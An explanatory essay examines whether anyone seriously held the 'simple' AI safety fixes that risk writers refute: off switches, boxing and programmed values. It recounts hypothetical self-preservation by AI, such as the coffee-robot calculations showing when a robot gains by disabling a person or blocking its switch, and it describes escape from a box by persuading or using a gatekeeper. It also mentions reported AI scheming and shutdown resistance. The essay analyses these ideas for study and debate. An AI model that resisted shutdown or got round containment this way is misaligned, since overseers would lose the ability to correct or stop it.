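# Did anyone seriously propose the simple AI safety fixes that risk writers refuted?

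## The three simple proposals and the charge that nobody held them

For about two decades, writers who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have refuted the same three ideas for preventing one: switch a dangerous AI off, confine it to an environment it cannot leave, or build good behaviour into it from the start. Critics reply that no serious person ever proposed these fixes, so refuting them was easy and proved little.

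Here, a simple proposal is any one of the three fixes, and a risk writer is an author who argues that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and who refutes simple proposals. Risk writers usually treat a simple proposal as a claim of sufficiency, that this one measure would be enough to make superhuman AI safe. The standard refutations have much less force against a more modest layer claim, that the measure helps as one safeguard among several.

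### The risk writers

Worry about clever machines is older than the present debate. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control (quoted in Burden, 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*).

Sustained work began around 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the book sets out the basic case for danger, tells a story of how disaster might happen, and discusses what to do. A companion website answers objections one at a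 time. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and an author of the leading AI textbook, published *Human Compatible* in 2019. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, classified the pathways to dangerous AI in a 2016 workshop paper and wrote about scepticism towards AI risk with Vemir Ambartsoumean in 2023. Much of the argument about off switches goes back to a 2008 paper and talk by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

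Risk writers do not all argue for the same thing. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) of *Human Compatible* points out that Russell defends a much weaker claim than the ones Bostrom dwells on. Russell assumes only that machines will eventually become smarter than people and that this deserves some worry. He does not assume a sudden leap in ability.

### Objectives, superintelligence and instrumental convergence

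The refutations start from the assumption that people give a machine an objective and the machine chooses the actions it predicts will best achieve it. Russell calls this the "standard model" of AI in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article drawn from his book. The objective might be to win at chess or to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible.

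Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his 2008 presentation, drew on economics for a reason to expect a very capable machine to fit this picture. A utility function gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is, and a theorem of economics holds that an agent is open to exploitation unless it acts as if it maximised the expected value of such a number. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting time and fuel and ending up no better off by his own standards. Omohundro expected that a machine able to rewrite itself would find and remove such flaws. Burden is more cautious, arguing that human-level intelligence does not require maximising anything, since people do not obviously do so, and that it is unclear whether greater intelligence would require it.

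*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. The definition doesn't specify how to build one. One route in the literature is an "intelligence explosion", in which a system improves its own intelligence and each improvement makes it better at making the next.

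In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) added two theses that underlie much of the later debate. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying in existence and keeping their present goals, because those means help with almost any goal.

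A machine can have reason to resist shutdown without fearing death. Suppose it achieves its objective with probability *p* if it keeps running and with probability *q* if people turn it off. For most objectives, *p* is larger than *q*. A machine that maximises its chance of success therefore gains *p* − *q* by staying on, and it has reason to resist shutdown whenever resisting lowers that chance by less than *p* − *q*. The argument fails for a machine too weak to resist with any success, and for unusual objectives that make *q* larger than *p*, such as turning itself off.

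Bostrom limited the claim to goals that extend into the future, and said the reason for survival holds "under a fairly wide range of conditions" and "to some degree". He added that for software that can copy itself, the survival of any particular copy may not matter much, and preserving the goal may matter more. The philosopher Gallow later tested the thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*, assuming that an agent's desires are picked at random. He found that rational agents tend to favour choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve their own desires. The second result agrees with Bostrom, though the tendency Gallow found is weaker than a near-universal drive.

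### Switch it off

The proposal, as risk writers usually put it, is that people built the machine and supply its electricity, so they can pull the plug if it starts to behave badly. The standard refutation, based on instrumental convergence, is that a machine pursuing almost any objective will fail at it once it is turned off, so a sufficiently capable one has reason to foresee the attempt and prevent it. It may also behave well until it can prevent a shutdown, so nobody tries to turn it off in time.

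Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot, an example chosen because it sounds harmless, will resist being turned off unless its designers take special care, since it can't play chess while it is off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced this argument to one conditional sentence and reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it. Russell gives the same reply and compares switching off a superintelligence to beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, "just by putting stones on the right squares". That instruction is correct but doesn't help a player whose opponent is better at the game.

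Later writers added obstacles to shutting an AI down that do not depend on the machine's goals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists several. A catastrophe might unfold faster than people can react. Societies might come to depend on AI for running power grids and much else, as they depend on the internet, which has no simple off switch either. Users might fight a shutdown, some states might grant machines rights, and criminals might control systems that nobody else can reach. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the companion website for the book *If Anyone Builds It*, stresses commercial motives. The most powerful AIs run in datacentres, and companies do not like to shut down systems that bring in revenue.

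Omohundro's argument is about what a capable machine would do, while the points about dependence and revenue are about what people would do and apply even if machines never resist anything. Those points are also less absolute, since an unwilling company can change its mind or a government can compel it.

### Keep it in a box

Boxing, or containment, means running an AI in a sealed environment with few or no channels to the outside. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, state the version that risk writers attack, which is that even an unfriendly AI will be harmless so long as it is physically isolated and restricted. Risk writers grant that a perfectly sealed machine is safe but reply that it is useless. To get anything out of it, people must at least talk to it, and a machine far cleverer than they are could persuade them to let it out or to act on its behalf.

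Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of the argument from persuasion. He defended the claim that "a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal", and tested it in role-play, with himself as the AI and a volunteer as the gatekeeper. Under his rules, the gatekeeper had to keep talking for an agreed minimum time and could not turn away from the screen.

If Anyone Builds It's *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* says that readers often mistake persuasion for the whole argument. It supposes that the AI may speak only to Alice, from whom everyone hopes to receive miraculous new technology. Alice will have to carry out many steps that she does not understand, since otherwise people could have invented the technology themselves. The AI can then act in the physical world through her. This version of the argument doesn't require anyone to be gullible, but it does require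 the AI's output to be too hard for people to check. That is plausible for a novel machine or drug, and less so for an answer that anyone can easily test.

Omohundro also replied to the proposal to keep an AI in a box, telling his 2008 audience that an intelligent system would treat any barrier as one more problem to solve. Russell replied that a smart enough machine would find ways to affect the world anyway. Slate Star Codex thought this reply was good as far as it went, but that Russell had a better one available. It argued that, since Russell imagines thousands of AIs doing everything from driving cars to curating social media, boxing all of them is about as plausible as boxing electricity.

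### Program it to be nice

This proposal has several versions. In the simplest, programmers write down rules or goals that rule out harm, and the machine follows them. Risk writers answer that a stated goal rarely captures everything people want, and that a machine that is very good at achieving the goal will sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out. The usual illustration is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and found that his food did too. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) reports Russell's view that nobody can list and correctly weigh all the goals, exceptions and caveats, or even know what the right ones are.

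Bostrom's well-known example is a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible, which converts the Earth into a paperclip factory. The obvious fix is to ask for one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown. Burden explains that Bostrom thought this would fail too, because the machine can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. Every recount raises the probability that the total is a million, so the machine has a reason to turn the planet into paperclip-counting equipment.

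On the standard account, fixed rules also fail. The first of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his science fiction, forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a household robot under that law should stop its owner from walking into traffic, and what it should do about a medicine with dangerous side effects. The MIT Press Reader's *Chasing the Mirage of "Ethical" AI* calls hardwired principles a "pipe dream" because they constantly conflict in practice, as they do in Asimov's plots.

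Some people propose not giving the machine a will to survive or to dominate, and expect that it will then have none. Russell answers that self-preservation will appear anyway, as a means to whatever objective the machine has. Others expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out for itself what is right. Risk writers reply with the orthogonality thesis, and Russell adds that making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse addresses divisible by 17. Hendrycks and colleagues say this hope assumes that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths would favour humans, and that a machine that knew them would act on them.

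This refutation is easy to misread because the risk writers themselves want machines with good values. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a superintelligence must have human-friendly motivations, and Yudkowsky's early project was a design for "Friendly AI". In 2016 Omohundro wrote that he had seen no evidence that aligning a machine's goals with human values was extremely hard. But he distrusted the simple version, which in his experience tended to bring back the same bad incentives in a more complicated form.

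### The charge

Critics say the risk writers were attacking a straw man. They claim that nobody with relevant knowledge seriously believed a plug, a box or a list of rules would be enough to control a superintelligence. They also claim that the refutations served to make the writers look deep and the doubters naive, and added little to anyone's understanding. Either claim could be true without the other. Respected researchers might have supported the proposals and still received a shallow answer. A refutation can also be instructive even if no expert ever made the mistake, as often happens in physics teaching.

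The way risk writers introduce the proposals makes the charge somewhat plausible at first. Omohundro told his audience that "you might think you can just unplug it". Hendrycks and colleagues included the off switch and Asimov's laws in a list of frequently asked questions, without naming anyone who asks them. Russell says the off switch is perhaps the most common response among AI researchers, but the only person he names at that point is Alan Turing, who by Russell's own account had little faith in it. In 2019, Slashdot carried a headline claiming that almost no one thought Asimov's laws could work for a truly intelligent machine.

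Some testimony counts against the charge that nobody held these views. Omohundro recalls that he expected listeners to accept his chess robot example and start on the engineering, but people stood up red in the face to dispute it, and hundreds of hostile forum posts followed. Russell mentions dozens of bad arguments he had read or heard at conferences. However, both men are parties to the dispute, and denying that a chess robot would protect itself is not quite the same as proposing that being able to unplug a machine is all the safety anyone needs.

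Risk writers also had few places to find the sceptics' considered views. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that sceptics have made their case mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and that hardly any scholarly work develops it systematically.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that many of the simplest ideas for reducing the risk prove insufficient on inspection, and they wrote for a wide audience, who may well think of those ideas. But a critic can accept all three refutations and still question whether disaster is likely. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls its central thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

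### The mirror-image charge

This complaint often appears alongside a different one, that risk writers invent an engineer who builds an enormously powerful machine and takes no precautions, when no real engineer would be so stupid. The companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book says that fifteen years earlier sceptics thought no developer would be foolish enough to let a powerful AI act freely. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument when he appeals to the "culture of safety in advanced societies", a passage Russell quotes in order to reject it.

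The two complaints are in tension. A person who says there is no need to worry, because any competent builder would keep the machine in a box, is relying on the box. That comes close to holding one of the proposals that, according to the straw-man charge, nobody held. The critic could reply that competent builders would take many precautions at once and that no single one has to be enough, but should then give some account of the others.

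Yudkowsky and Soares now answer the complaint about engineers by pointing to what engineers do. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that AI companies are making every effort to connect their systems to the internet, and that they let these systems run arbitrary code within limits that regularly fail.

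## How to decide whether a position was seriously held

People use "straw man" loosely in the dispute over the simple proposals. They may mean that risk writers distorted a view, answered one that only careless people hold, or made one up. Philosophers who study argument have separate names for these faults, and proving each one requires different evidence.

### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

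In the standard straw man, an arguer distorts what an opponent said and refutes the distortion. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) gives the example of a philosopher who suggests changing the American Philosophical Association's job interviews because they are expensive and stressful. A colleague replies that completely abandoning the system would be undesirable, though nobody had suggested abandoning it.

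In *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, Talisse and Aikin (2006) identified a form of the fallacy, the weak man, that requires no distortion. Ribeiro (2008), in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, explains that an arguer can misrepresent the state of a whole debate by choosing a relatively weak opponent to answer. Aikin and Casey give the example of a critic who argues that local food saves very little fuel and then dismisses the whole movement. The critic may be right about fuel, but the movement's supporters also want to sustain local farms, so the point doesn't justify the dismissal.

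An arguer creates a hollow man by inventing a silly position, attributing it to a vaguely described opponent and refuting it. Aikin and Casey say the phrase "some say" is often a sign of one. Omohundro's "you might think you can just unplug it" sounds similar, but a missing name is weak evidence that the position was invented, because introductory talks and FAQs rarely name opponents, even when opponents are easy to find.

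A critic who alleges a straw man needs the original statement. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, hold that the only way to detect a misrepresentation is to know the correct version, though the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton noted how hard it can be to determine someone's real position. The misrepresentation must also affect whether the reply succeeds. A risk writer who shortens a sceptic's argument does no harm if the reply works just as well against the full version.

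To show that a risk writer attacked a weak man, a critic has to name someone who had publicly made a stronger case before the refutation appeared, and show that the writer passed over that person while claiming to have answered the doubters. A hollow man is harder to prove, because the critic has to show that nobody held the view. Failing to find anyone after a long search supports the charge but doesn't prove it, and finding even one person who sincerely held the view refutes it.

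"Someone said it" is only a partial defence for risk writers. Take the claim that an off switch alone would make a superintelligence safe. Critics who make the hollow-man charge say nobody held this view, so a single sincere believer proves them wrong. Critics who make the weak-man charge agree that some people held it, but say that the best-informed sceptics held something more defensible and that risk writers treated refuting the off-switch claim as an answer to all of them. Finding a believer therefore confirms part of the weak-man charge. Finding more would not help the risk writers unless some were among the best-informed sceptics.

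On Aikin and Casey's account, answering a weak argument becomes a fallacy when the arguer uses it to close a discussion prematurely or to make opponents look incompetent. They point out that refuting a bad argument that many people accept can improve a discussion, and that logic textbooks are full of arguments few sensible people would make. A risk writer does nothing wrong by explaining to newcomers why unplugging an AI might fail and then taking up harder objections. The writer would commit the fallacy by answering only the unplugging argument and concluding that the doubters have not thought about the problem.

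Critics of the risk writers can make the opposite mistake, which is to improve a poor argument and present the improved version as what the speaker meant. Aikin and Casey call this the iron man. Their example is the American politician Eric Cantor, who denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended him by arguing that taxes fell overall under Reagan. That was a different claim, easier to defend, and it made the interviewer look ill-informed even though she had her facts right. Reading "we can just unplug it" as shorthand for a careful system of safeguards could unfairly make the people who answered it look ill-informed too.

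### Who spoke and how much they claimed

Critics usually say that nobody *serious* held the simple proposals, so it matters who the speaker was. A published research proposal is the strongest evidence, because its author had to work out the details and expose them to criticism. A researcher's recorded remark in a talk or interview comes next. It shows what a knowledgeable person was willing to say, though that person might not have defended it in print. Statements by executives, politicians and scientists from other fields are weaker evidence, and statements by members of the public are the weakest. Although public opinion cannot show that experts held a view, it can show that a risk writer addressing general readers had good reason to discuss it.

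Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, applies a stricter standard. He discounts non-experts and also calls most AI researchers the "wrong experts", since knowing how to build AI does not make someone an expert on its safety, just as an expert on cement may know nothing about where to place emergency exits. This is a reasonable standard for deciding whose predictions to trust, but using it to decide who counts as serious would make the hollow-man charge very hard to disprove. Many people specialise in AI safety because they already doubt the simple fixes. Critics who say that no competent engineer believed in the off switch are talking about people who build AI, so those people should count.

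It also matters how much the speaker claimed. The off switch shows the range:

| Strength of claim | What it means for an off switch |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency against a superintelligence | However capable the machine becomes, people can turn it off, and they need no other protection |
| Adequacy for foreseeable systems | People can turn off any machine that anyone is likely to build in the coming decades |
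| Layer claim | Powerful systems should have an off switch as well as other safeguards |
| Question | Why not just turn it off? |

The standard refutations count against the claim that an off switch is adequate only when combined with a further premise about how soon machines will be able to defeat the switch. They hardly affect the claim that a switch is one useful layer of protection, since a switch that a superintelligence could disable may still stop a weaker machine. Someone who asks why nobody can just turn the machine off has not taken a position, unless the question is rhetorical. One sign that it is rhetorical is that the person goes on to conclude that safety research is a waste of money, since that conclusion relies on an answer to the question.

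A simple proposal can reasonably be called seriously held, in the sense the critics deny, if a researcher claimed in print or in a recorded remark that it would be sufficient against a superintelligence. An expert's published claim that the measure would be useful as one layer of protection shows only that the expert valued it. A celebrity's claim that it would be sufficient shows only that the idea was in circulation.

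Dates and repetition also help. Omohundro could not have been answering a 2015 remark in 2008, but such a remark can show that someone still held the view after he answered it. Someone who repeats a proposal years later probably meant it the first time.

### The catalogues and their bias

Three surveys make it much easier to find such statements. Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote all of them.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reviews proposals for reducing the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level in many domains. It sorts the proposals into measures for society to take, external constraints on the machine, and designs meant to make the machine safe from within. It cites more than 300 sources, so a reader can often trace a proposal to its author.

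Sotala and Yampolskiy considered confinement and "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, among the most promising medium-term options. For the long term, they favoured value learning, in which a machine learns what people care about, and human-like designs. Sotala worked at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so a kind of boxing had support among people worried about AI risk. That makes it hard to dismiss boxing as an idea only foolish people held. But it doesn't show that sceptics relied on boxing, and calling a measure promising in the medium term is far from claiming that it is sufficient.

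Yampolskiy's 2021 paper sorts 35 objections to worrying about AI into six groups. The technical objections include "We can Always just Turn it Off", and the ethical ones include "Superintelligence is Benevolence", the hope that a machine will turn out good. Boxing has no entry of its own, although Yampolskiy quotes it from Russell's list of flawed suggestions. He also drew on a list by Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and sceptic, which is a useful check on a catalogue compiled by a risk writer. However, Yampolskiy includes web developers among the people whose opinions on AI safety he thinks get too much attention.

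Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a follow-up with the same main title, quote many sceptics and reply to them.

The two later surveys are openly partisan. Yampolskiy wanted to find ways to reduce scepticism, at least among AI researchers, and he compares that scepticism to climate change denial. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy classify sceptics "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that the sceptics are mistaken.

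This affects how they use quotations. They report a recurring assurance that AI "is easily contained" and that developers will test it thoroughly. They illustrate it with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who could not take horror stories about AI seriously because he doubted that anyone would deploy it widely before testing it extensively. His remark doesn't mention containment. In their passage on off switches, they also quote someone who says, correctly, that anyone can pull the plug on the chess computer Deep Blue and beat it to rubble with a hammer.

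People looking for bad arguments tend to find them, so an entry in these surveys proves little until someone reads the original. The claims missing from the surveys may be more informative. Yampolskiy and his co-authors had good reason to quote any researcher who claimed that a switch or a box would control a superintelligence. If most of the statements they collected prove weaker than that when traced to their sources, that is some evidence that few researchers made the strong claim on the record. It would not rule out the unrecorded conference conversations that Russell and Omohundro recall.

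### The chip for murderous thoughts

In their 2023 survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy write that sceptics very commonly argue that people have little to worry about because they can simply turn off any misbehaving AI. As an example, they quote a proposal to put a chip in the machines' brains "to shut them off if they get murderous thoughts". The quotation looks like clear evidence that someone seriously proposed a fix that risk writers refuted.

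They don't name the speaker in the passage, and in their references they list the author as "Think, B.", mistaking the website Big Think for a person. The title of the 2011 video they cite identifies the speaker as Michio Kaku, a theoretical physicist at the City College of New York who is well known for his popular books and broadcasts.

The same words appear in the transcript of Paul Hoffman's interview with Kaku for Big Think on September 29, 2010, more than two years after Omohundro's talk. Hoffman asked whether he believed in the coming singularity, the supposed moment when machines overtake people. Kaku said he didn't know, because physical limits on silicon chips might end the steady growth of computing power. He thought machines as smart as people were conceivable by the end of the century, but that machines as smart as monkeys were a better guess. Monkeys can make their own plans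 and don't have to obey anyone, so robots at that level could be dangerous, and he wanted to install the chip then. He compared the idea to Asimov's Three Laws.

In context, Kaku suggested the chip because he expected the robots to become dangerous, not to argue that people had little to worry about. He was also talking about a robot as clever as a monkey. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy mention that condition in square brackets, but then give Omohundro's reply that a superintelligent machine would probably disable the switch. That reply is a good answer to *P*, which Kaku had not asserted.

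A more relevant objection is that a machine can be dangerous without the murderous thoughts the chip is meant to detect. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser has none, and even a robot of modest ability could hurt people while pursuing some other goal.

Kaku later agreed with the risk writers that a sufficiently advanced machine would defeat the chip. In Curiosity Daily's *Michio Kaku on Interstellar Travel, Artificial Intelligence, and Immortality*, a podcast episode apparently from 2018, he again proposed the chip for the end of this century, but said that robots in the 22nd century would be able to remove it and that people should merge with them then. *Robots will need 'chipping' to stop murderous thoughts* (Rivers, 2018) reported in February 2018 that he had made a similar concession in a question-and-answer session on Reddit.

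He did sometimes dismiss the danger, but on the grounds that it was far off. In *Powerful predictions for the future from a leading physicist*, Creighton (2018) quotes him saying that robots with artificial superintelligence were a hundred years away, "so I'm not worried".

Kaku counts as a public figure here because his research is in string theory. Creighton writes that "no one knows more about the world of tomorrow" than Kaku, and praise like that helps explain why a risk writer might want to answer him. Kaku claimed the fix was adequate for foreseeable systems, and he put an end date on that claim. He repeated it over about eight years, so it was not a slip of the tongue.

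Kaku's remark is therefore good evidence that a prominent person sincerely proposed a shut-off device for dangerous robots, but it is no evidence that anyone thought such a device would control a superintelligence. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy come close to a weak man when they use the remark to represent AI risk sceptics, and close to a straw man when they answer it as though Kaku had been talking about a superintelligence.

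## Researchers who said a dangerous AI could be switched off

Kaku doesn't work on AI, so his chip proposal is weak evidence of what computer scientists believed. Several of them did discuss switching off a dangerous machine. The earliest famous case is a single sentence by Alan Turing, which people often treat as more important than he did.

### Turing and Wiener

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a lecture that BBC Radio broadcast in May 1951, Turing mainly defended the view that it is not altogether unreasonable to call digital computers brains. He also asked where people would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. He answered that people would feel "greatly humbled" even if they could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes this answer.

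Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who include Russell, call this "Turing's idea", but Turing neither recommended it nor predicted that it would work. He granted the point only for the sake of argument, with the words "even if we could". He then said that the new danger can give people anxiety, which suggests he didn't think the power supply settled the matter. He only supposed that a switch might work, which is weaker than even a layer claim.

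Norbert Wiener was the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that people could have the power to stop a machine and still fail to use it. When a machine works faster than its operators can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

He compared the operators to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner could stop the machines on any day, but he goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped them six months earlier.

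Wiener's argument requires only a fast machine and a slow operator, so it applied to equipment that already existed in 1960, whereas Omohundro's requires a machine that can foresee a shutdown and prevent it. An automatic cut-out, such as a fuse, could partly solve Wiener's problem because it can act faster than a person. But an engineer can build a fuse only for a fault that somebody has thought of and can measure, and Wiener argued that people often lack that information. He concluded that anyone using a machine they can't interrupt in time had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want.

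Wiener also wrote that the "man in the street" assumed people could interfere at any time with a machine that people had made, and that many had "pooh-poohed" the dangers on that basis. He named none of them and didn't accuse his colleagues of the mistake. But he was describing his own audience at the time, so risk writers did not invent the assumption forty years later.

### What sceptical researchers said in 2015

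By 2015 the argument had moved to whether a machine would resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite comments by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, on switching off AI. They also cite a 2015 article by Del Prado for the view that an AI has no reason to resist unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. An off switch depends on that view, though the view is not itself a safety proposal. If machines never resist, an off switch will work on a clever machine as well as on a stupid one, provided that people notice the trouble in time.

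Other researchers didn't rely on a switch. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) asked Yann LeCun (then Facebook's director of AI research), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal) and the founders of the start-up Vicarious about superintelligence. According to the magazine, none of them expected it to arrive without warning. The article mocked the idea that researchers would install "self-destruct countdowns". People who think a danger is remote have little reason to design an off switch for it, so showing that the switch would fail doesn't answer them.

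### The argument on Facebook

In September 2019 LeCun and several other researchers argued about shutdown in a public Facebook thread, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces. LeCun had posted a link to "Don't Fear the Terminator", an article he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published in *Scientific American*. LeCun and Zador argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, and that intelligence does not produce this drive "any more than horns do".

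A commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that LeCun had never directly addressed instrumental convergence, which requires no such drive. Russell then offered a toy example using a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions that lead to new situations with known probabilities, and some situations bring a reward. His robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance of a shutdown. Russell said nobody could address this point because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

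LeCun gave five replies:

1. Once the robot has brought the coffee, it no longer has any reason to preserve itself. "You can turn it off."
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
3. Competent builders would include a way to add terms later, if the machine behaved badly in ways they had not foreseen. People shape each other's objectives in a similar way, through education and laws.
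4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and needs leave it open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would "win every time" if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

He added that he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well, but thought it mattered only in a "fantasy world" where engineers clever enough to build a superintelligence would give it a moronic objective.

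### The coffee robot in numbers

Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 0.05 chance that the person switches the robot off first. Suppose also that disabling the person lowers the robot's payoff by *c*, perhaps because it takes time or battery power. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected payoff is 0.95. If it disables the person, it is certain to deliver and gets 1 − *c*. Disabling the person is therefore the better choice whenever *c* is below 0.05. In Russell's version only coffee counts, so *c* is zero and any chance of a shutdown makes disabling the person the better choice.

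LeCun was right that this robot is easy to fix. If his safeguard term subtracts 10 for harming a person, disabling the person is worth 1 − *c* − 10, which is at most −9, so the robot leaves the person alone. Any penalty above 0.05 would be enough, even when *c* is 0.

Zador also questioned whether switching off the human is the robot's best solution. A robot that is not all-powerful would have to consider retaliation, or "protector robots" that people build to guard themselves. This makes *c* larger in the numbers above. If attacking the person carries a 10% chance that somebody destroys the robot before it delivers, the attack is worth at most 0.9, and the robot does better by accepting the risk of being switched off. An all-powerful robot, Zador added, has endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch.

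Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is also one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador's force field also gets past LeCun's penalty. Suppose that disabling the person costs 0.01 and that blocking the switch costs 0.02 and hurts nobody:

| What the robot does | Expected value to the robot |
|---|---|
| Leaves the person and the switch alone | 0.95 |
| Disables the person, with no penalty | 0.99 |
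| Disables the person, with a penalty of 10 for harm | −9.01 |
| Blocks the switch, which no penalty covers | 0.98 |

The designers can penalise blocking the switch as well. The robot's best plan is then whichever unpenalised trick reduces its reward least, which might be distracting the person or making the coffee while everyone is asleep. The penalties work only if every way of avoiding shutdown reduces the robot's reward by at least 0.05 in total, so a single method that the designers miss can be enough for the robot to avoid shutdown.

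Richard Mallah, another participant in the thread, restated Russell's objection that there are too many caveats to list. Russell compared the omissions to what economists call externalities, things that an objective leaves out and that pursuing it damages. A government can measure and tax pollution, but putting a price on a machine's manipulation of what people want and believe is much harder.

How much this matters depends on how good the robot is at finding tricks. Designers can list every bad option open to a robot with six possible actions, but not every bad one open to something that plans better than they do. They could also have the robot learn a penalty from training instead of writing the list by hand. LeCun said that autonomous systems would need a trainable part in their objective so that their handlers could teach them to behave. A learned penalty might cover tricks that nobody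 had thought of, though the designers could not be sure that it covered them all.

LeCun's remark that "You can turn it off" after the coffee arrives is correct for a single cup. The robot then has no reward left to lose, so it gains nothing by interfering with the switch. But people mostly want an off switch so they can stop a machine partway through its work, and many jobs have no natural end. Suppose the robot has an order for twenty cups, each worth 1, and before each cup there is a 0.05 chance that somebody switches it off for good. If it leaves the switch alone, it delivers about 12.2 cups on average. If it disables the switch at the start, it delivers all twenty, so disabling is worthwhile if it reduces the robot's reward by less than about 7.8, compared with 0.05 for one cup.

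### Would anyone build it?

Much of the remaining disagreement was about whether engineers would build unsafe machines. LeCun compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would certainly kill people, and asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who was more optimistic than Russell about giving machines human values, also asked why anyone would build a machine without them. Russell answered that people do it all the time, citing social media systems that maximise clicks.

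LeCun replied that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his case, because people who were not stupid had given a very powerful system the wrong objective and the company found out afterwards. LeCun thought it was an ordinary case of engineers correcting a mistake. Both readings fit the facts. Competent people did choose a bad objective, but they could fix it because nothing in the software prevented them, so the episode leaves open whether they could change the objective of a machine that resisted.

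LeCun's third reply, that builders can add new terms later, faces the same difficulty as the switch. By Bostrom's argument, a machine that pursues its present objective has a reason to keep people from changing that objective. LeCun answered that people can modify a machine's firmware, which they can't do with one another. That is a real advantage as long as they keep access to the firmware.

He also said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that until somebody had a hint of a design for one, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". That was reasonable in 2019 but has dated badly. Gruetzemacher (2026) cites recent research in which AI systems schemed, deceived people and resisted shutdown.

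Bengio, who moderated much of the discussion, thought the disagreement was about whether people can handle the gap between a machine's objective and their own values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell was not. The figure was Bengio's guess, and neither man had offered it. If failure meant human extinction, the remaining 0.1% would mean nearly eight million expected deaths, so two people could agree about the odds and still disagree about how much to worry. Bengio was also concerned that as systems grow more powerful, mistakes do more harm and come with less warning.

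LeCun ended close to this position. He thought he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system with a bad objective that nobody could change and enough power to threaten humanity. He considered that risk low because existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since nobody designed fossil fuel companies to endanger humanity.

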